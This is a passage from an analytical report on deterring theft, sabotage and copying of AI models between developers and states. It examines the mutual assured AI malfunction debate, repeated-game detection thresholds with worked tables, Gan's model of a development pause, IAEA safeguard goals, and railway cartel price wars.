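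Responding is still worthwhile if it reduces the chance of future thefts enough. If A fears losing another 10 to one more theft, the response has to make that theft at least 30 percentage points less likely. A response to a routine theft could easily meet this condition, but a response to a theft that decides the race could not, because A would have little left to protect. B may therefore doubt A's threat most when B has the most to gain from stealing.

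A can address this by choosing responses that also protect it, such as shutting B out of its services, which it would want to do after a theft anyway. It can also commit itself in advance by law. Since 1991, an American statute has required the president to impose sanctions on any government that the president determines has used chemical weapons. The United States applied it to Russia in 2018, after a nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in England. But the second round of sanctions, due after three months, came about nine months late. A legal requirement makes a response more likely, but politics can still affect it.

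The threat is also weaker if the victim has more to lose from a long dispute. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China replied in October with new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November each government suspended its new measure for a year. China had shown that it could retaliate strongly enough to make the United States reconsider an export restriction, and it could do the same in response to any penalty for stealing weights.

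Companies have unequal stakes too. A developer with a valuable secret model cannot usefully threaten to steal from one that publishes its weights. It would do better to withdraw something the offender needs, such as access to a cloud service or a large customer. A small developer may have nothing like this to withdraw, so its threat would depend on its government.

### Finding a response that fits a theft

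No response can give the victim its secret back. Compensation is possible in principle, but the amount depends on how the loss is measured. It could be based on the price of training the model or on the value of the lost lead, which could be many times larger, particularly if the thief is a state that wants the model for military research. A response based on training costs may be too small to deter theft, while one based on the lead may strike everyone except the victim as wildly disproportionate.

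Deterrence and proportionality also conflict when thieves often escape detection. If A catches one theft in four, a penalty equal to B's gain leaves stealing very profitable. To deter theft, A would have to make B lose at least four times its gain each time it caught B. The law of countermeasures does not clearly allow such a multiple, because it ties the response to the injury and rules out punishment. A state that wanted heavier penalties would have to find them among lawful acts of retorsion, which have no such limit.

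Restricting the thief's access to computing power is probably the most fitting response to the theft of model weights. Stolen weights are useful only to someone with the chips to run them, so restricting additional chips would reduce what the thief gains as well as punishing it. There is also a natural time to lift the restriction, because the stolen model loses its value as newer ones overtake it. The response would work badly against a thief that already had enough chips, or one whose access to chips the victim's government was already restricting for other reasons, as the United States does with China.

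Sabotage is easier to match with a response. If B delays A's training run by a month, A loses about a month and can claim the cost of repairs and extra computing. If A discovers a hidden flaw years later, the loss is harder to estimate, since A may not know how much harm the flaw did in the meantime.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most severe proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other state, so its rivals would disable any project to build it before it finished. The rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and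 finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this would be less likely to start such a project.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the comparison has misled their critics, because MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A state would sabotage a project it considered an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. The likelihood of failure would deter the project's owner, even if the owner could never find out who caused it.

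*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies an older distinction to MAIM. Deterrence by denial persuades an adversary that an act will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds. MAIM begins as denial and becomes punishment if the attacks spread beyond the AI project.

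Reciprocity differs from both because it depends on a promise. Under MAIM, a state can come under attack if its project is too advanced and can be safe if it stays behind, whether or not it has stolen or sabotaged anything.

### The dispute over what rivals can see

MAIM requires states to judge how far a rival's project has advanced, though it doesn't require them to detect a breach. Jason Ross Arnold doubts they can make that judgement. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly for this reason. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Progress may come too fast for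 spies to follow, or take place in too many laboratories for them to watch.

Arnold adds that the spying itself could make things worse, because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its secrets. This is a serious problem for combining MAIM with a promise not to steal weights, because the victim of a break-in couldn't easily tell whether the intruder had come to monitor progress or to copy weights.

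Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility into rivals' progress is dangerous, but reply that it would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to rely on inspections and other transparency measures instead of spying. This addresses the objection that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but not the objection that MAIM makes uncertainty more dangerous, since a state that misjudges its rival's progress under MAIM may attack that rival.

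Abecassis argues that the plan for transparency is circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but rivals would resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with the spying and cyber capabilities they already have and add verification later. This is plausible for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but less so for the research inside them.

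### The dispute over red lines and credibility

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, everyone recognizes a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a war. They also doubt that sabotage would succeed, that victims could tell who did it, and that leaders would believe in the danger strongly enough to act. A state that threatened sabotage might itself be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war.

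Hendrycks and Khoja reply that retaliation and attribution are the wrong tests for MAIM, and that it does have a red line. They say states should act when a rival starts an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the line is.

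Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about attribution seems right for denial but not for the rest of the doctrine. They also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A training run that fails for no obvious reason won't do that, because its owner will probably suspect its own error. To send a warning, the saboteur has to let the victim know that the failure was deliberate and what prompted it. The victim will then have a good idea of whom to retaliate against.

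Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different problem with credibility. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The three also feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and they called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

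Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They think a saboteur has enough weak points to target, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. They expect the hair trigger to develop by itself if states do nothing, and think that agreed steps of escalation would make it less dangerous. Their argument about vulnerability is good for a project that depends on one or two enormous sites, but gets weaker as developers spread training over more sites.

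### The dispute over whether sabotage would work

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a version saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. He also fears that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond.

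The RAND researchers also argue that a state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If nothing worse can happen, the state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. The threat deters only if the threatened loss is greater than the value of the project, which means threatening other things the state values. That moves MAIM from denial towards a much more dangerous kind of punishment.

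Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that states could draw earlier red lines if recursion proved too fast. They also say MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions.

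This reply sets a much lower standard. A doctrine that slows a rival and reveals its intentions may be worth having, but it does not assure malfunction. The evidence on the other side is also limited, since players in an exercise don't face real losses and Stuxnet is one case from a different industry. Abecassis leaves room for deterrence but would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more and have more time.

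### Threatening sabotage while promising not to commit it

A state cannot promise never to sabotage its rivals and also threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Sabotage in this agreement includes preventive sabotage, so carrying out the threat would break the promise. Preparing to carry it out may also break the promise. A state that wants to disable a data centre at short notice would probably try to gain access to its systems beforehand, and the owner would see that access as attempted theft or the start of an attack.

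The parties could add an exception to the promise, so that each agrees not to sabotage the other unless the other starts an intelligence recursion. The two commitments would then be consistent, but the promise would be only as reliable as the evidence about recursion. A state that wanted to slow a rival down could easily claim to have seen signs of recursion, because AI systems already do much of the work at leading developers.

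It would be better for both sides to promise not to start a recursion. Sabotage would then be a response to a breach, much as in detection-triggered reciprocity, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of this kind to support agreements on limits. A treaty would also matter legally, because building superintelligence does not violate any general rule of international law. Without a treaty, a rival has no breach to respond to and normally cannot claim self-defence unless there has been an armed attack. A cyber operation that paused a training run forbidden by treaty could conceivably qualify as a countermeasure, unlike a missile strike, if it fell short of force and the owner could resume its lawful work afterwards.

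Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a preventive attack. He admits that promises alone would not create enough trust, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment and protection against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This approach fits the three promises much better than MAIM does, because each side could protect its own project without threatening the other's.

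This depends on neither side believing that the other is about to win for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that such a belief would give a state an incentive to start a preventive war, especially if its rival could not credibly promise not to use AI to dominate it. A state in that position might break even a sincere promise not to sabotage. It might also prefer to steal the leading model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to war if it could no longer hope to sabotage its rivals' projects or steal their models. A country that expects to fall far behind may therefore refuse to promise to give up both theft and sabotage unless the leader offers some protection in return, such as a share in the benefits or a limit on how far ahead the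 leader will go.

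## How likely detection must be

A party that could gain by cheating will weigh that gain against how severe the response would be and how likely the victim is to detect the breach. Game theory can show how likely detection must be to deter cheating, but nobody has measured most of the quantities involved for AI developers.

### A repeated game with an unreliable alarm

In Axelrod's game, each player learns exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that developers A and B see only an alarm, which may stay silent after a breach or sound when nobody has cheated. Economists have long used such models to study competing firms. MIT's *6.254 : Game Theory with Engineering Applications* gives an example that Edward Green and Robert Porter studied in 1984. Firms can see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price could be due to a firm producing too much or to weak demand.

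A and B keep their promises until the alarm sounds, then both stop cooperating for a fixed number of periods before they resume cooperation. Six quantities determine whether this rule works.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ***g*** | What a party gains at once by cheating in one period |
| ***b*** | The benefit of cooperation that it loses in each period of punishment |
| ***d*** | The discount factor, or how much a payoff in the next period counts relative to one now (Axelrod's *w*) |
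| ***L*** | The number of periods that a punishment lasts |
| ***q*** | The probability of an alarm after a breach |
| ***f*** | The probability of an alarm when nobody has cheated |

Start with the cost of a punishment. A party loses *b* in the first period, and the same loss one period later counts as only *db*. Over *L* periods, the total is

*b* + *db* + … + *d*^(*L*−1)*b* = *b*(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*).

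This is slightly too high, because a party that is cooperating also expects some losses from false alarms. Let *D* be the true cost of entering a punishment. In each period of cooperation, there is a probability *f* that a false alarm will start a punishment in the next period, which is an expected loss of *dfD*. A party that is already in a punishment does not face that risk, so each period of punishment really costs it *b* − *dfD*. Therefore *D* = (*b* − *dfD*)(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*), and solving for *D* gives

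*D* = *b*(1 − *d*^*L*) / (1 − *d* + *df*(1 − *d*^*L*)).

Now compare this cost with the gain from cheating. A breach brings *g* immediately and raises the probability of an alarm from *f* to *q*. An alarm costs *D* from the next period on, which is worth *dD* today. Cheating does not pay if

*g* ≤ *d*(*q* − *f*)*D*.

Detection deters cheating only to the extent that *q* exceeds *f*, because even a party that keeps its promise faces punishment with probability *f*. The condition also covers parties that plan to cheat repeatedly, because if one breach followed by good behaviour leaves a party worse off, so does each further breach.

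Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, derives a condition of the same kind for two partners who can each work or shirk. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, covers the special case with no false alarms and permanent punishment, where the largest gain the rule can deter is *dqb*/(1 − *d*). Dasdan shows in a computer-checked proof that if this rule cannot sustain permanent cooperation, no other rule based on the same public alarm can. The proof assumes that a party can always get at least what it would get if everyone cheated. Penalties from outside the game, such as restrictions on chips, could leave a party with less than that and so deter larger gains.

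### A worked example

Let each period be a quarter of a year, and let *b* = 1, so that one unit is the benefit of a quarter's cooperation. With *d* = 0.97, a payoff a year from now counts about 11% less than one today. Suppose the alarm detects half of all breaches in the quarter they happen in, so *q* = 0.5.

With a year-long punishment (*L* = 4) and *f* = 0.02, *D* is about 3.56. The rule can then deter a gain of at most 0.97 × 0.48 × 3.56, or about 1.66. The table gives this limit for other cases.

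| Length of punishment | No false alarms | False alarms in 2% of quarters | False alarms in 20% of quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One year** | 1.85 | 1.66 | 0.64 |
| **Permanent** | 16.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

Permanent punishment can deter cheating for much larger gains than a year-long punishment can, but false alarms weaken it more. A 2% false-alarm rate lowers the largest gain at which it still deters cheating by about 40%, compared with 10% for a year-long punishment. If the first false alarm will end cooperation permanently, the parties expect less from cooperation and so have less to lose by cheating.

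Solving the condition for *q* gives the detection probability needed for a particular gain, *q* ≥ *f* + *g*/(*dD*). The results below keep *f* at 2%.

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if punishment lasts a year | Detection needed if punishment is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 5% | 3% |
| **1** | 31% | 7% |
| **3** | 89% | 17% |
| **10** | Impossible | 53% |
| **20** | Impossible | Impossible |

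"Impossible" means that cheating would be worthwhile even if the alarm detected every breach. With a year-long punishment, this is true of any gain above about 3.4. The parties could also choose a punishment between the two extremes. If the alarm detects half of all breaches, deterring a gain of 3 takes nine quarters of punishment, and deterring a gain of 5 takes 18. A longer punishment would increase the damage from false alarms without being needed for deterrence, which is why Wolitzky considers permanent punishment too harsh when the alarm is unreliable and the parties are patient.

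It is also wasteful for both parties to stop cooperating when only one may have cheated. Wolitzky shows that if each party has its own alarm, the one whose alarm sounds can pay the other and cooperation can continue. The payment must be at least *g*/(*q* − *f*), or about 2.1 for a gain of 1. The suspect will pay only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than the payment. This method depends on attribution, because an alarm that cannot distinguish A's breaches from B's does not show who should pay.

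### Small repeated gains and one large gain

The formula gives very different results for probing and for weight theft. A developer that copies a rival through its public service gains a little each quarter and has to keep copying to keep gaining. If the copying is worth 0.3 a quarter, the threat of a year without cooperation deters it as long as the victim detects it in at least 11% of quarters. Anthropic's record with mass copying suggests that a seller can detect it much more often than that.

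Anthropic had no cooperation to withdraw from the distillers of 2026, so *b* was zero. When *b* is zero, *D* is zero too, and even certain detection deters nothing. Lawful access to American models would give Chinese developers something to lose. Heavier penalties would also help, since doubling *b* doubles the largest gain that the rule can deter.

A distiller can also reduce its risk by sending fewer queries. This lowers *g*, but it may lower *q* much faster, because the patterns that expose a large campaign are harder to see in a small one. If the chance of detection falls to the false-alarm rate, continuing doesn't make the distiller any more likely to be flagged. A promise not to probe is therefore easier to enforce against mass copying than against occasional use, which also does less harm.

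A thief of model weights needs to succeed only once. Permanent punishment deters a theft worth 10, or two and a half years of cooperation, only if the owner has at least a 53% chance of detecting it. The most capable state attackers may be much harder to catch. If the owner has only a 10% chance of detecting them, permanent punishment deters thefts worth up to about 1.6. That is almost exactly the limit for a year-long punishment when the owner detects half of all thefts.

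The formula may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that *b* stays the same after a breach. A company that needed access to a rival's model may no longer need it after stealing the weights, in which case the theft would weaken the penalty as well as bring the gain.

### When only the victim sees the alarm

The example assumes both parties see the same alarm. In practice, a developer's alarms are in its own logs. If A stops cooperating because of something only A has seen, B may not know whether A is punishing a breach or committing one. *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) treats private monitoring as a separate problem that makes cooperation harder.

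*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies a similar problem among companies that have promised to tell each other about security breaches. Each company wants to receive the others' reports but hide its own breaches, because disclosing them could drive away customers. In the paper's model, a monitor publishes a rating of each company's honesty. If the companies are patient enough, nearly full cooperation is possible with a monitor that detects concealment more than half the time and wrongly accuses an honest company less than half the time. Patient companies can also cooperate this fully without a monitor if they can report their suspicions of each other on a shared platform.

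These results do not establish how patient AI developers must be, but they suggest that developers could strengthen deterrence by reporting their existing alarms to each other or to an assessor they all trust.

### When one side expects the contest to end soon

The discount factor also includes the chance that the parties will keep dealing with each other. If A believes there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody will win the AI race for good, after which no promise will matter, A's discount factor falls from 0.97 to 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873. The table shows the largest gain that the rule can then deter A from taking when *q* is 50% and *f* is 2%.

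| Chance each quarter that the contest ends | One-year punishment | Permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.66 | 9.4 |
| **10%** | 1.31 | 2.9 |
| **25%** | 0.89 | 1.2 |

Permanent punishment loses most of its deterrent effect because most of it would fall in years that A no longer expects to matter. This makes a promise about weights harder to enforce, because that promise needs the heaviest punishment.

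Both parties have to meet the condition, so the one that expects the earlier end sets the limit. Even a patient party may decide to cheat first if it knows that its rival expects an earlier end, because it then has good reason to expect a breach. If both sides knew the exact date of the end, cooperation would unravel, as it does in Axelrod's game when the players know which round is the last.

The table understates the problem because it leaves out any effect a breach has on who wins. Suppose winning is worth 1,000 quarters of cooperation. A theft that raised A's chance of winning by one percentage point would then be worth 10 quarters of cooperation, more than even permanent punishment could deter in the original example. A promise not to steal is therefore least reliable when the parties believe that the race has a single winner and is nearly over.

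### Late detection

Late detection weakens deterrence only slightly if it merely delays the punishment. If the owner of stolen weights takes nine months longer to identify the thief, the punishment counts for about 9% less at the time of the theft. The delay weakens deterrence much more if the offender can use the extra time.

An offender that probes keeps gaining from copying every quarter. A gain of 0.5 a quarter is well below the limit of 1.66 that applies when the victim can detect copying every quarter. But if the victim checks only once a year, still with a 50% chance of detecting the copying, the offender gains about 1.9 before the check. The punishment it then risks amounts to a loss of at most about 1.6, valued at the start, so the offender benefits from copying.

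With theft, the victim may respond too late. Restricting the thief's chips is much less useful once the thief has built a successor to the stolen model. The response itself can also take time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses this problem for agreements that limit AI development through devices on chips. If the devices enforce the limits, a state could secretly prepare a way around them. After detecting the breach, its rival would still have to work out how to remove the limits from its own chips, while the cheat built up a lead. The rival could respond immediately if it could simply leave the agreement.

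### Gan's model of a pause

In November 2026, Gan modeled how much detection an agreement needs when the time to respond is limited. In the model, two countries, one of them ahead, have agreed to pause AI development. Either can secretly resume work. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too and they race. Otherwise, the cheater gains a lead that Gan assumes is decisive.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
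|---|---|
| **It cheats, and its rival does not respond in time** | 3.2 |
| **Both countries pause** | 2.5 |
| **Both countries race** | 1.0 |
| **It waits while its rival advances** | 0.6 |

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, its expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. When *p* is about 32%, this equals the 2.5 it would get by keeping the agreement.

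At the start of the pause, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret, so its rival has 12 months to detect the work. A 32% chance of detection in that time takes surprisingly little monitoring, since a search that would take 31 months on average to find the work is enough.

The threshold is low because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over cooperation, while a failed one loses 1.5. If success were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 83%.

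Monitoring that is enough to deter a breach also may not stop one. A country might cheat anyway because it has misjudged the odds or cares more about dominance than Gan assumes, and at the 32% threshold it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. That is well beyond the most that the countries in the example would accept, which gives a 49% chance of detection at the start.

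The window then shrinks as computing power grows. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so the window falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and to 5.7 months after two years. Finding secret work in less time takes more monitoring, and once the window falls below 6.89 months, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. This happens at month 18.9 of the pause, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed.

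The date moves a lot when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **The victim needs two months to resume development** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
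| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never holds |
| **The country behind has as much computing power as the leader** | Never holds |

The last row matters for agreements between close rivals. A country that is six months behind but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so its rival's window is too short from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring could make such an agreement possible, because the window would then need to be only about 3.5 months.

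A fixed standard for detection can also become too loose. At the start of Gan's pause, finding a breach within a year is soon enough. But if a country starts cheating in month 12 and its rival finds out ten months later, the rival has met the standard but was overtaken more than a month before. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or ending the pause sooner. A scheduled end can help here, unlike in the repeated game, because the rival may resume work before the cheating country catches up.

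Several assumptions favour the agreement. Gan assumes that findings are always true, so neither country resumes development over a false alarm. Gan also assumes that the threat to resume is credible, which requires that a country do better by racing than by waiting while the other side advances. The risks of catastrophe are much higher in the scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model, so the leader would at first rather wait than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

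Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, which makes cheating look more attractive than it may be. In the simulation, the leader resumes work after a 36-month pause and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If only that milestone matters, the country behind gains nothing decisive by cheating. The exact numbers of months are therefore much less reliable than the finding that growing computing power shortens the window.

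Theft of model weights could shorten the window further. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up because it has to do its own research. If it stole the paused leader's weights, it could catch up as soon as it got them running. A pause would therefore also need a promise not to steal weights, or security good enough to make that promise unnecessary.

### The numerical goals of nuclear safeguards

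Nuclear inspectors have used detection goals of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. One aim of its standard agreement with states is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) explains that an advisory group turned this aim into four quantities in 1977: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

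The amount that matters, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The time allowed for detection is based on the conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The table compares these estimates with the goals in NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020).

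| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal** | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| **The same materials in chemical compounds** | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| **The same materials in spent fuel** | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Gan's response window also depends on how soon the offender could have something its rivals can no longer take away. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability in a test for missing material. It also describes an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting a large shortage. These figures are close to the 2% and 50% in the quarterly example, but they apply to single tests rather than to everything a state might do in three months.

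Cochran points out that the one-month goal is much longer than the 7–10 days a state would need to make parts from metal. He finds that estimate reasonable because he calculates that American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Inspectors could therefore meet the goal and still find the breach after the parts were made. Cochran adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, or for the agency to prepare a report and send it through its board to the UN Security Council. By his standard, the window must be long enough for inspectors to find the breach and for governments to decide on a response.

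Actual inspections also fell short of the goals. According to FDD (2017), in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the facilities that held plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material. A more serious failure came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War: Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. NTI explains that inspectors had missed it because they had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious links to Iraq's declared facilities. A state that runs a stolen model in an undeclared data centre would present the same problem.

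AI developers could set goals in the same way, with a different time limit for each kind of breach. For distillation, detection within a few weeks may be soon enough. However, a thief with enough chips could be running stolen weights within days. To respond before then, the parties would have to detect the theft during the copying or very soon afterwards, and have a response agreed in advance.

IAEA inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring what remains and comparing it with a state's records. However, Cochran estimates that measurement errors at a large plant for reprocessing spent fuel could hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month. The owner of an AI model cannot use an inventory to detect that someone has copied its weights, because copying leaves the original files in place.

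## False alarms and cycles of retaliation

How far to believe an alarm depends both on how often it sounds without a breach and on how common breaches are, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose an alarm sounds in 2% of quarters without a breach and, as before, detects half of all breaches. If 1% of quarters contain a breach, then 10,000 quarters contain 100 breaches, and 50 of them raise an alarm. The other 9,900 quarters raise 198 false alarms. Only 50 of the 248 alarms, or about one in five, are real.

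If 10% of quarters contain a breach, the same alarm goes off 500 times for real breaches and 180 times falsely, so about three in four alarms are real. An alarm is weaker evidence of a breach when the agreement is working well, because breaches are rarer.

Suppose a developer should punish only when it is more than 80% sure of a breach. At a base rate of 1%, a single alarm would justify punishment only if its false-alarm rate fell from 2% to about 0.13%. The developer could instead add a second alarm and act only when both sound. If the two make errors independently, both will sound in 25% of breaches and 0.04% of clean quarters, so 86% of double alarms will be real. But the developer would then detect half as many breaches, and the largest gain from a breach that a year-long punishment could offset would fall from 1.66 to 0.92. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because moving weights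 to new servers for a legitimate reason could set off alarms on both the files and network traffic.

### Punishing a rival that probably did nothing

If the threat of punishment works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. The parties can work this out, so they may be tempted to ignore the alarms. But if they did, cheating would go unpunished, and the parties would have a reason to cheat.

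Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled this problem with firms that see the market price but not each other's output. The firms form a cartel and agree to produce less to keep the price high. They also agree on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they all raise their output for a fixed time and then cut it again.

In the model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price must be due to weak demand. They still start a price war when the price is low, because otherwise overproducing would carry no risk and restraint would stop being in each firm's interest. A firm also gains nothing by sitting out a price war, because it would lose sales while the others raised their output.

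By this reasoning, no firm would skip the punishment alone, but all of them would be better off skipping it together. AI developers that talked after an alarm might well agree to skip it, and if they expected such an agreement, the threat of punishment would deter them less.

The firms in the model also cannot punish one suspect separately, whereas AI developers can cut off a single company. This spares the others, but an innocent suspect knows it did nothing wrong and may treat the penalty as an unprovoked breach.

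### The cost of keeping the threat

False alarms have a price even if everybody behaves. With a false-alarm rate *f*, cooperation lasts 1/*f* quarters on average before an alarm starts a punishment of *L* quarters. The share of time that the parties spend punishing each other is therefore

*fL*/(1 + *fL*),

which follows from a formula in Green and Porter's appendix. With year-long punishments, it comes to about 7% of quarters at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 44% at a rate of 20%.

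Violations that offer larger gains take longer punishments to deter, so the losses from punishment are also larger. Throughout the table, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the detection probability is 50%.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain it deters | Share of quarters spent punishing |
|---|---|---|
| **4 quarters** | 1.7 | 7% |
| **9 quarters** | 3.2 | 15% |
| **18 quarters** | 5.1 | 26% |

If two developers have a 2% chance of a false alarm each quarter and punishment is permanent, there is a 55% chance that a false alarm will end their cooperation within ten years. The risk is higher with more parties. Six developers form 15 pairs, and at the same rate per pair, there is a 26% chance each quarter that at least one pair will have a false alarm. If any one alarm ended cooperation for the whole group, the agreement would not last long.

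Green and Porter point out that a cartel may do best to accept somewhat lower profits in normal times, because its members then have less to gain by cheating and need fewer and shorter price wars. AI developers could similarly promise less, for example by banning mass copying but tolerating occasional probing.

### Price wars on the railways

Economists have tested this theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. Cartels were still legal, so the committee openly set freight rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic, but any member could secretly offer its customers a discount.

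*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain the prices. Porter rejected the second explanation. By his method, the cartel was stable in about 246 of the 328 weeks and in price wars for the remaining quarter. Green and Porter give a hypothetical example, with values close to Porter's estimates, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

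Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the data and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. He found that unexpected changes in demand set off price wars. He also looked for signs of real cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the grain, but found little evidence that they set off the price wars.

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, reached a similar conclusion using grain prices. They compared the prices New York traders had expected, judging by futures contracts, with the actual prices. The cartel tended to break down after the traders had been wrong. This evidence makes it likely that the railways often punished each other for bad luck, but it doesn't prove that nobody cheated, since a small secret discount might not have shown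 up in a railway's share of the traffic.

The railways also resumed cooperation each time, which is encouraging for reciprocity. Occasional breakdowns don't mean an agreement has failed. But the railways had two advantages over AI developers. They could all see the same freight market, and no railway could win the grain trade for good during a ten-week price war.

Like the railways, a cartel that sold bromine before the First World War had price wars. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used the cartel's records to trace some of them to the members' inability to monitor each other.

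### How one error keeps tit for tat going

The punishments in these cartels end on a fixed date, but retaliation under tit for tat has no set end because each player copies the other's last move. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and B gets a false alarm about A in the first round.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise, but gets a false alarm | 3 | 3 |
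| **2** | Keeps it | Breaks it, to punish A | 0 | 5 |
| **3** | Breaks it, to punish B | Keeps it, because A did in round 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **4** | Keeps it, because B did in round 3 | Breaks it, to punish A | 0 | 5 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat until one player makes another error. During this cycle, each player averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

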